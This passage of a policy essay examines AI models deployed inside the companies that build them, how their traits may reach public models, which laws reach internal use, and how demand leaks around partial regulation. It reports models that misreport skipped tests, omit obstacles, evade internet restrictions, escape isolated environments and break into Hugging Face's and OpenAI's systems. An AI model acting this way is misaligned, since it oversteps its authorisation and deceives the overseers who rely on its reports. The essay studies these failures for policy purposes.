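Nobody seems to have measured what the California and New York laws have changed. Repeating the goodbye audit would be a good start, because the original ran before either law took effect. Researchers could open accounts in those two states and in states without such laws, then compare both groups with the 2025 results. If manipulative replies fell only in California and New York, companies would be running separate versions. If they fell by a similar amount everywhere, the laws could have changed what companies do in other states too, or companies could be responding to lawsuits, which threaten them across the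 country. Testing an app that no one had sued would help distinguish these explanations.

The audit would need to include break reminders and responses to suicidal users, because the laws require these but don't mention goodbyes. From July 2027, California will also collect annual figures on how often companion apps refer users to crisis services. An increase could mean that the apps were getting better at recognising users in danger, or that they had more such users.

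## Evidence from AI used inside the companies that build it

A chatbot's developers have often used it at work for months before the public can rate it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Employees use such models to write code, prepare training data and run experiments, and they mostly keep using the ones that save them work. At that stage, no buyer has chosen the model and outside bodies may not have tested it. The model may then help to build its successor, so employees' preferences can affect what the company later sells.

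Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal use as a stage before public release and point out that internal versions of models often have fewer restrictions than public ones. Researchers at AI companies often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and a company may let an internal model read private code or start training runs.

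Stix and colleagues expect internal use to become more important. An AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers are its researchers, so a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on the market. The leading company can use its model to extend its lead, while selling the model would let rivals benefit too. Companies that sell to the public have reasons to invest in safety, because failures drive away customers and damage their reputation. Stix and colleagues argue that these reasons are weaker for internal use, where companies are tempted to drop safeguards that make a model less capable. They acknowledge that their account of internal systems is partly speculative, since companies disclose so little.

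The expectation that companies would release less has proved only partly correct. Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos model only to approved organisations, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but both cited safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models within a few months, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

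### How an internal trait could reach the public

Suppose engineers at an AI company try two unreleased coding models. The first stops and tells them when it cannot get a test to pass. The second keeps trying and finishes more jobs, but it sometimes reports that a test passed when it had skipped it. The engineers are busy and prefer the second model. Its habit of misreporting could then reach a public model in several ways:

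- The company trains the public model from the second model's parameters.
- It uses the second model's finished work as training examples, which is a form of distillation.
- It has the second model grade a successor's answers, and the grades favour reports that sound like its own.
- It has the second model write the tests that the successor must pass, and those tests miss skipped work.

Before release, the company tests the public version and may train it to refuse dangerous requests. This can remove a habit of skipping work if somebody tests for it. But the flattering GPT-4o update reached the public because no test in OpenAI's release process measured flattery, and skipped work may be harder to notice.

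Companies have confirmed parts of this path. At Anthropic, a Claude model checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude plays a very active role in designing the next Claude. Anthropic warns that today's rare cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers don't want, could compound as models build their successors. But no company seems to have published a case of tracing an unwanted trait from an internal model to a public one, so the complete path remains a plausible inference.

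Techniques can spread between companies' models faster than traits can, even when the model that found them is unreleased. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. It was supposed to report this only inside the company, but it got past restrictions on its internet access and posted the method on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. When another company tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the contest, it produced an entry that built on the method.

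### How much of the work AI does

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

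AI generates 75 percent of new code across Google, up from 25 percent in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) summarises an October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. According to the report, AI wrote over 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Staff delegated 11.9 percent of changes entirely to AI agents in September, up from 7.5 percent in April, and people still reviewed those changes before release.

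If that share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, half of all changes will be fully delegated in about 2030, or around the start of 2028 if it instead keeps growing by the same percentage each month. Two data points aren't enough to tell which is more likely, but either way people will probably keep choosing among internal models for some time. Internal deployment therefore still looks like breeding in the sense described earlier.

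DeepMind also reported no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. Its index of Gemini's abilities, based on 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, up from 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. The assessment drew on a survey of only 12 senior staff. Mathur reports that in November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in developing its successors was driving the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, although Kavukcuoglu was speaking after three further releases.

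A model has less influence over its successor when it writes code than when it decides what to build. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked several models what they would have done next. A Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. Researchers still seem to be better at setting direction, so for now an internal model is more likely to pass on its traits through the details of its work than through its choice of goals.

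Anthropic's measure of success on coding tasks gives some idea of what internal users reward. A session counts as a success if another Claude model judges that Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Much of the rise must be real improvement, since engineers notice when a training job keeps crashing. But a session can also count as a success if Claude makes mistakes that neither the engineer nor the judge notices. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, which makes such mistakes easier to miss.

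Internal models also compete with other companies' models. The Decoder, citing Business Insider, reports that Google allows some DeepMind employees to use Anthropic's Claude Code. Google's engineers could therefore reward a competitor's public model by preferring it, and that model's tendencies could affect the code behind Gemini.

### Persistence and staying within limits

OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that the ability to work alone for long periods, which engineers value, is correlated with a tendency to look for ways round restrictions, which they don't want. Earlier models usually gave up when a restriction blocked them. The model that posted on GitHub, which could work on its own for very long periods, often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way round the restriction. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, and the company discovered it only through internal use.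 It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what it had done. It was less "lazy" than its predecessors, meaning that it gave up less easily. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. ITPro quotes her as saying that the company wants its development to be safe everywhere but has an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

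The release decision kept that model from the public, but later models may still have the trait. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). GPT-6.1 had a similar fault. The newer model may have inherited it, or similar training may have produced it twice.

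The problem extends beyond OpenAI. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to. But METR also wrote in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. So the evidence that agents cut corners is much stronger than the evidence for the scheming that Stix and colleagues fear most.

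### Would companies select for control?

Developers also have selfish reasons to want models they can control. In July 2026, agents running an internal OpenAI research model escaped from an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. A developer harmed this way has more reason to fix the problem than the maker of a companion app has to stop its app from keeping users in conversation when they try to say goodbye. The developer's engineers are also better than most consumers at judging a model's work.

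OpenAI has delayed training to keep its models under control. In an interview quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. In September, after a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, the company paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened containment.

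Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that an OpenAI employee was also encouraged by the company's decision to take down a "well loved" internal system, even though this slowed internal progress. The example supports both sides, because managers chose control over speed but had to overrule staff who liked the system. Mowshowitz welcomed the decision but warned that repeatedly patching individual failures without finding the underlying problem leaves a growing danger.

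A calculation with invented numbers shows when staff would choose the careful, more controllable model on their own. Out of 100 jobs, the persistent model finishes 80 and the careful one 70. Each finished job saves three hours, so the persistent model saves 30 hours more. But it oversteps its instructions twice, and each overstep takes 20 hours to repair if somebody notices it. Repairing both would take 40 hours, so the careful model saves more time overall only if staff notice more than 75 percent of oversteps. If each overstep took 200 hours to repair, that threshold would fall to 7.5 percent.

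Internal selection is therefore likely to work against spectacular failures, such as a break-in, even if monitoring is poor. It protects much less against small, hidden ones, such as a skipped test. Harm to outsiders affects selection only to the extent that the company expects it to lead to lawsuits, regulation or bad publicity.

Better monitoring favours the careful model. In October 2026, METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reported. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

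### Which laws reach internal use

Purchasing rules offer little help here because GSA's clause leaves out most AI that contractors use themselves, and the White House Accord is voluntary. A few laws do mention internal use.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of these assessments every three months. A violation can cost up to $1 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act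 Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

SB 53 requires a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that the law does not define the word. A company could therefore call months of use an experiment and skip the review. The law also requires companies to report incidents, but mainly those involving deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A company could probably keep quiet about a model that misreports its work.

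New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contains nearly identical provisions on internal use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). Large developers must register with the state by then, and registration is already open (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The state learns from registration which companies to watch, but not which models they run internally.

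EU law is less clear. The AI Act exempts systems used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a system is on the market or in service. Kwon and Casper argue that neither exemption should cover a model that employees use to build commercial products, because the Act counts a company's "own use" as putting a system into service. According to a recital, part of the Act's explanatory text, a general-purpose model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system that is in service. But the recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Whether writing the next model's code counts as essential is untested. Kwon and Casper's argument also depends on the model being used within the EU, so the Act may not cover a model used only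 by employees in California.

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories must assess risks throughout the model's life, including before release. But they must send regulators a detailed report only when they put the model on the market. If a model stays inside the company, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

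| Rule | Status in December 2026 | When it reaches internal use | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Large developers' catastrophic risks; review before "extensive" use | Summary every three months; incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, for models with a link to New York | Summary every three months; incidents within 72 hours |
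| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models apply | Probably when a company puts a system into service in the EU for its own use | Documents on request |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, approved July 2025 | Throughout the life of a signatory's model with systemic risk | Safety framework and serious incidents; detailed report only at market entry |

These provisions require assessments and reports, and in most cases the company decides which changes are important enough to disclose. None of them gives a well-behaved internal model an advantage over a badly behaved one, so they are weak selection rules. Still, a company that has to describe a problem to a regulator may be more inclined to fix it. Strict rules that apply only at release could make matters worse by giving companies a reason to keep their strongest models internal for longer.

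California may go further. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order emergency shutdowns and limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Independent testing during development could catch a problem with a model's behavior before staff come to rely on the model. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI had asked in August for SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. OpenAI may have wanted its competitors to bear the same costs.

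### Objections to stricter rules

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Stix and colleagues, but regulating internal use more heavily faces serious objections. Kwon and Casper, who favour more oversight, acknowledge that broad rules could burden ordinary research and that detailed reports could expose trade secrets. They reply that regulators already handle confidential information from banks, drug companies and nuclear plants. This answers the second objection better than the first, since an AI model can change every day, far more often than a reactor's design.

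Others object to detailed rules because AI changes faster than such rules can follow. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for this reason. According to CBS News, the venture capitalist David Sacks, who used to advise President Trump on AI, goes further and says that AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves. The pauses at OpenAI give his view some support. But the company made several of its largest changes only after the break-in at Hugging Face had become public, so outside pressure may have contributed.

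### Data that could settle the question

To apply Price's equation, described earlier, researchers would need to know how often each internal model oversteps its instructions or misreports its work, and how much it contributes to later models. Hours of staff use would be a rough measure of that contribution, and the model's share of its successor's code and training data would be a better one. If models that overstep more also contribute more than equally capable ones, selection inside the company works against control. If they contribute less, the developers' own incentives favor control. Comparing each model with its successor would then show whether the trait is inherited.

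Companies already collect some of this information. *How we measure alignment* reports that OpenAI records signs of misalignment at successive steps of training. But raw counts can mislead when monitoring improves. If a model oversteps in 10 of every 1,000 sessions and the monitor catches 60 percent of these, the company records 6. If a later model oversteps in only 7 and a better monitor catches 90 percent, the company records 6.3, which makes behaviour seem slightly worse even though it improved. Researchers should therefore replay the same tasks with each model and use the same monitor throughout. Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, but OpenAI found that models that did better in one of its tests still tended to do better in real use.

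To test directly whether successors inherit honesty, researchers could have a candid model and one that misreports its work each build a small successor, with the same goals and computing power, and then compare how honest the successors are. The experiment need not be expensive, since Claude agents in one Anthropic project carried out open-ended safety research with about $18,000 of computing power. But that project's findings did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so results from small successors might not hold for large ones.

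Outsiders can do some of this work if companies give them access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI companies' internal agents partly with models and information the companies shared. California could also ask for figures on oversteps and internal use in the summaries it already receives every three months.

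## Where demand went when AI and other industries were partly regulated

Governments have often restricted one part of a market and left close substitutes alone. When such a rule takes effect on a known date in some places but not others, researchers can compare how behaviour changed in each over the same weeks. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that the places share. It can show whether the rule only moved demand elsewhere, as the strong claim about leakage predicts, or lost just part of its effect, as the weak claim predicts.

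### Age checks on adult websites

Since January 2023, 25 American states have passed laws that require pornography sites to verify visitors' ages, for example with a government ID. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors, including adults, in most of these states. Its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. All three have foreign owners, so distance from American courts doesn't explain the difference. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) suspect that Pornhub complied because it was better known and had already been through a scandal over illegal videos.

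Brown and colleagues used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. They followed each state from 16 weeks before Pornhub's block to eight weeks after, and compared it with states that had no block during that time. Because the company that runs the panel knows where each household is, the researchers could see visits and place them in the right state even if the visitor used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else.

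The table shows average weekly minutes per device on the 25 largest adult sites. The "after" column applies the effects the researchers estimated for the second month of the block.

| Sites | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | 2.39 | 1.41 | −0.98 |
| Ignored the laws | 2.29 | 2.78 | +0.49 |
| All 25 | 4.68 | 4.19 | −0.49 |

A *leakage rate* is the increase in the uncovered segment divided by the decrease in the covered one, both measured against what would have happened without the rule. Here it is 0.49 divided by 0.98, or 50 percent. Sites that ignored the laws gained half of the time that the restricted sites lost, and people spent the other half away from adult sites.

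Brown and colleagues attribute the 1.41 minutes that remained on the restricted sites mainly to VPNs. If the aim was to end all viewing on those sites from the states concerned, these minutes also count as lost effect, and the rate becomes (1.41 + 0.49) / 2.39, or 79 percent. The lower rate measures how much customers moved to other suppliers, but the higher one is more useful to a legislator who wants to know how much of the block people undid.

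The gap in coverage mattered at least as much as leakage. Before the laws, people spent 49 percent of their time on sites that later ignored them. Even with no leakage and no VPNs, total viewing could have fallen by at most 51 percent, but it fell by only 10 percent.

These figures count against the strong claim, since total viewing fell. They are less encouraging about selection, because the share of viewing on sites that ignored the laws rose from 49 to 66 percent. An AI rule with a leakage rate of 50 percent could likewise shrink the market but shift it towards developers that don't comply. Those developers would gain customers, along with revenue and user feedback for their next models.

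Nearly all the displaced viewing time went to XVideos and XNXX, which were free, familiar and much like Pornhub. The shift was mostly complete after a week and remained stable for the eight weeks of the study. The panel also recorded visits to more than 200,000 smaller adult sites, but Brown and colleagues found no meaningful movement to them.

The panel included only adults and missed private browsing, so the study can't show how well the laws protected children, and the indirect evidence is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, but viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without.

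Other measures of the same laws' effects are harder to turn into a leakage rate. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google searches to compare each state that had a law with a weighted mix of states without one. After three months, searches for the main compliant site were down 51 percent, searches for the main non-compliant site were up 48.1 percent, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6 percent. The first two figures are percentages of different totals, so their similar size does not mean that the gain offset nearly all of the loss. If the compliant site began with 100 searches and the non-compliant site with 60, the first would lose 51 and the second would gain 29, a leakage rate of 57 percent. Google also records VPN users at the location of their VPN server, so some of them are missing from their state's figures.

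Fortune (2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the Americans who had been asked to verify their age online said they had found a way round it. Switching to a less regulated site was about twice as common as using a VPN. But in the browsing data, VPNs preserved almost three times as many minutes as switching did. The survey counted people rather than time, and heavy users may be more willing to set up a VPN. The survey also covered sites where visitors could show an ID, which Pornhub didn't allow in most of these states.

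### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned in late April. Economists used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to study how the block affected programmers' work.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports the best-known result, a 50 percent fall in output, but the result is narrow. On a normal day, about 2.4 percent of the programmers in the sample published a software release. In Italy, this share fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to Austria and France, for two working days and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Three broader measures of these users' activity showed no significant change.

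The two economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 users for four working days before the block and four after it, and found no significant effect on overall output, although Italians resolved about a third fewer reported problems in their code. Less experienced programmers became about 8 percent more likely to produce something on a given day, possibly because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which beginners find hard to spot.

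Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Beyond Code*, using 16 weeks of data on 88,022 users. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4 percent relative to France and Portugal during the block, then returned to normal. Among the newest quarter of users it fell by 15.2 percent, whereas the earlier study had found a small rise among beginners. The longer study deserves more weight on lasting effects, since four days is a short time in a software project, but the conflict over beginners remains unresolved.

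None of these papers gives a leakage rate, because they measure programmers' work rather than their use of ChatGPT. They do show that people looked for ways around the ChatGPT block. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Google's index of searches for VPNs, which runs from 0 to 100, was 52 points higher on the first working day of the block than it would otherwise have been. The effect faded over the next three days. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, was about 9 percent higher that week. It is not known how many of these people got back into ChatGPT.

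Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs hardly affected their results, because the results look much the same in the first week, when they assume few people had a VPN. But searches for VPNs peaked at the start of that week, so this check is weaker than it seems.

Bonabi and colleagues also tested whether programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the block did not affect. If many had, productivity should have fallen less in the programming languages that Copilot supported. It fell by 5.2 percent in those languages and by 8.5 percent in others. They see no evidence of substantial switching. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it is in the direction that switching would produce, so a moderate amount remains possible.

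The papers disagree about whether programmers had other chatbots to switch to. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. According to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard reached the European Union only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Those dates suggest that Italians had few good substitutes, although the order did not cover Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model.

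An Italian programmer today could choose from dozens of models and run some of them on a laptop. Blocking a single product would probably disrupt less work than it did in 2023, and more of the demand would escape the block. The 2023 block also removed one product from everybody for a few weeks, whereas a selection rule that made careful models slightly more profitable would give users much less reason to look for a VPN.

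### Employers' restrictions and blocks on DeepSeek

Employers also restrict AI tools, and their staff can use their personal phones instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many companies forbid VPNs on work devices. This may be why the drop in software releases appeared only among programmers who listed an organisation, since people at home could get round the block more easily.

The leakage rate is the share of restricted use that moves to unapproved tools. It differs from the share of employees who use unapproved tools, because some of them would have used those tools anyway. Suppose a company has 100 employees, of whom 60 use a chatbot through the company's account and 10 use one on their phones. The company closes the account, and the number using one on their phones rises to 34. A survey would then show that 34 percent of staff use unapproved AI, but the leakage rate is the increase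 of 24 divided by the original 60, or 40 percent. Calculating it requires the same survey from before the restriction. Network records would not include the phone use.

Whether blocking the Chinese model DeepSeek works depends on what the block is meant to prevent. Italy blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, again over privacy. Because the model has open weights, users who lose the app can still reach the same model through a European or American host. That switch is a success if the aim was to keep personal data out of China, but complete leakage if the aim was to reduce the use of a model that writes insecure code or answers some questions misleadingly. A study that counted only app downloads would record a fall in use in either case.

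### Mortgages outside the banks

The longest of these natural experiments comes from American home loans. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required banks to hold more capital against some of their mortgage business and supervised many banks more strictly. Many of the new requirements did not apply to non-bank lenders (often called shadow banks), which make similar loans but take no deposits. These lenders' share of new mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

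Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru compared places where regulation of local banks increased a lot with places where it increased less. Banks cut back more where the rules had tightened more, and non-banks filled part of the gap. The economists then used a model of the mortgage market to estimate how much of the non-banks' growth came from regulation. Their May 2017 draft, as Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* reported, attributed up to 55 percent to regulation and another 35 percent to technology such as online applications. The version published in 2018 attributed about 60 percent to regulation and 30 percent to technology. Both sets of figures are model estimates rather than direct observations.

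The 60 percent figure is also a share of the non-banks' growth, not a leakage rate, which is the share of the banks' lost loans that moved to non-banks. If the rules had led banks to make 150 fewer loans and non-banks had made 100 more, 60 of them because of the rules, leakage would be 60 divided by 150, or 40 percent.

Mortgage borrowers choose a lender afresh for each loan and get nearly the same product whether or not the rules cover that lender, much as a software company can send its next request to a different AI model. Over eight years, new online lenders entered the market and made the uncovered segment more attractive than when the rules tightened, a change that an eight-week study could miss. Leakage from an AI rule could likewise grow as developers outside it improved their products.

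According to Chicago Booth, online non-bank lenders relied almost entirely on support from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Conditions on which mortgages these companies would buy could therefore have applied to lenders that bank rules did not cover. App stores, cloud providers and sites that host models are in a similar position in AI, but most are private companies that would need their own reasons to cooperate.

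### Carbon prices and dirtier substitutes

Economists have studied leakage most thoroughly in climate policy. If one country charges factories for their carbon emissions, production may move to countries that don't. Meredith Fowlie's 2009 paper *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* models this in an industry with a few large producers, only some of which are regulated.

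In a simplified version, two firms with equal costs sell the same product, and the price falls steadily as total output rises. A carbon charge that covers only the first firm raises its costs, so it produces less. The price then rises, which makes extra output profitable for the second firm. Under these assumptions, the second firm adds one unit for every two that the first one cuts. If both emit the same amount per unit, leakage is 50 percent. If the second firm emits twice as much per unit, leakage is 100 percent and total emissions don't fall. If it emits more than twice as much, total emissions rise.

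Uncovered firms also replace more of the output a covered firm cuts when there are more of them. One replaces 50 percent, while four together replace 80 percent. The example leaves out the possibility that the covered firm cleans up its production, which would reduce emissions without reducing output.

Fowlie applied her full model to electricity in California, which imports much of its power. In the model, a rule that exempted out-of-state producers cut emissions only about a third as much as a rule that covered all producers.

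The lesson applies to AI if "emissions" means how often a product does something harmful. The teenagers who left Character.AI may be an example, because some rival apps used manipulative goodbyes more often. A regulator therefore needs to know how often the substitutes do harm as well as how many people use them.

*Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, reports that most studies of climate policies already in effect found limited evidence of carbon leakage. It attributes this to low carbon prices and government measures to prevent leakage, and adds that companies can't easily move factories. The finding doesn't show that leakage would stay limited under a high carbon price without such measures.

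*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews forecasts and studies of past effects. The forecasts predict less leakage when a scheme covers more of the world's emissions. The studies of past effects found leakage through electricity trade between American states, and through investment that moved away from the European Union's scheme and China's pilot schemes. Results for trade in goods and shifts within companies were mixed. The electricity result makes sense because power from a neighbouring state is identical to local power and arrives through existing cables.

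The type of policy may also affect leakage. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD paper, covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. Stricter policy at home led to more emissions from producing imported goods. This increase came from carbon taxes and emissions trading, because countries that used them imported more and bought from dirtier producers. Support for cleaner technology tended to have the opposite effect. Subsidies give nobody a reason to leave the regulated part of the market, so paying for safer AI models may cause less leakage than penalising unsafe ones. However, subsidies cost public money, while a carbon tax raises it.

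### What made leakage larger or smaller

The cases differ in how easily customers could switch, whether anybody enforced rules against the alternatives, and how good those alternatives were.

| Case | Cost of switching | Enforcement against alternatives | Alternatives | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult sites | Almost none | Very little during the study | Two large, free rivals | 50%, or 79% with VPNs |
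| ChatGPT in Italy | Low at home, higher at work | Employers' bans on VPNs | Few rival chatbots | Not measured, but VPN searches jumped |
| Mortgages | Low, since each loan is a new choice | Lighter rules by design | Nearly identical loans | Partial |
| Electricity under carbon prices | Low where cables exist | Varies by scheme | Identical power | Found between US states |
| Factories under carbon prices | High | Varies by scheme | Imported goods | Limited or mixed |

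No case here shows that leakage reached 100 percent. The comparison suggests that AI rules are most exposed where switching is easy, enforcement is weak and substitutes are good. It is too small to separate these three causes, since adult sites had all of them at once.

A ministry bound by a purchasing rule can't lawfully buy from vendors that don't meet it, so few of these buyers should switch to such vendors. Vendors may still sell more of their less carefully developed models to other customers. Companies that aren't bound by any rule can switch quickly. DoorDash, for instance, expected to replace most of its Chinese models almost at once. If a costly evaluation rule applied only to some developers, customers would therefore leave those developers faster than factories move to avoid a carbon price.

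Demand for companion apps is harder to predict. People grow attached to a particular companion, which makes them reluctant to switch as long as the app stays open and pleasant to use. A rule that only stopped apps from manipulating users who say goodbye might drive few of them away. A ban that closed the app would take away the companion, and its users would find free competitors in the same app store, much as Pornhub's visitors found XVideos.

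Enforcement can help without reaching every supplier. XVideos and XNXX accounted for about three quarters of the time people spent on non-compliant sites among the top 25. Action against those two might have prevented most of the switching, unless viewers had then moved to smaller sites. VPNs require a different remedy. Brown and colleagues discuss age checks built into phones and computers, which would still work when someone used a VPN. Sites could ignore the age information, however, so a regulator would need both device checks and enforcement against sites.

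### Whether AI developers move

Leakage can also occur when producers leave. In the United Nations University article *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to countries with fewer rules. He names no developer that has done so.

A company's threat to leave a regulated market is weak evidence that it will leave, because threats are easy to make. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days, he said that the company had no plans to leave.

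AI developers may also be less likely to relocate than heavy industry. A carbon price applies where the factory stands, so a company can escape it by building the next factory abroad. The AI Act mostly applies where a product is sold or used, so a developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would have the same duties towards its French customers. It could avoid those duties only by giving up the customers, as Pornhub did when it blocked whole US states while its owner stayed in Canada.

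AI companies have held products back from Europe. Bard became available in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU four months later, after privacy regulators had raised questions about it. Staggered launches can also have commercial causes, but in this case a rule delayed a product's release and did not cause its developer to relocate.

Moving makes more sense for internal deployment, which the AI Act may not cover outside the EU. A company could keep its strongest unreleased models away from its European offices without closing any of them or telling anyone, so counts of headquarters or jobs would not show this kind of move.

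Carbon research offers a better method. In *Environmental policy and investment location*, D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025) used firm-level data to estimate how a country's carbon price affects the chance that a firm puts production capacity there. They accounted for the greater stakes for firms that use energy-intensive technology or can't easily switch fuels. A similar study of AI would record where each developer trains its models and where its staff can use unreleased ones, before and after a rule takes effect. It would compare developers that the rule burdens heavily with those it barely affects, and account for electricity prices, chip supply and subsidies, which also influence where companies build data centres. If the heavily burdened developers moved more of their work than the others did, that would be evidence that the rule caused them to relocate it.

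## When rules change products outside the market they cover

A rule can also change products sold to people it does not cover. After the European Union required phones to charge through a USB-C port, Apple adopted the port worldwide, including in the United States, where no law required it. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give this as an example of the Brussels effect, but they doubt that AI will follow the same pattern. If it did, a selection rule could also change AI products outside the market it covers, which could offset some or all of the leakage.

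### When one version is cheaper than two

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in a 2012 paper. She gave five conditions for it:

- the market is too large for companies to abandon;
- its government has the expertise to write rules and the power to enforce them;
- its rules are stricter than those elsewhere;
- the rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, as opposed to capital;
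- companies find it impossible or too expensive to make a separate product for each market.

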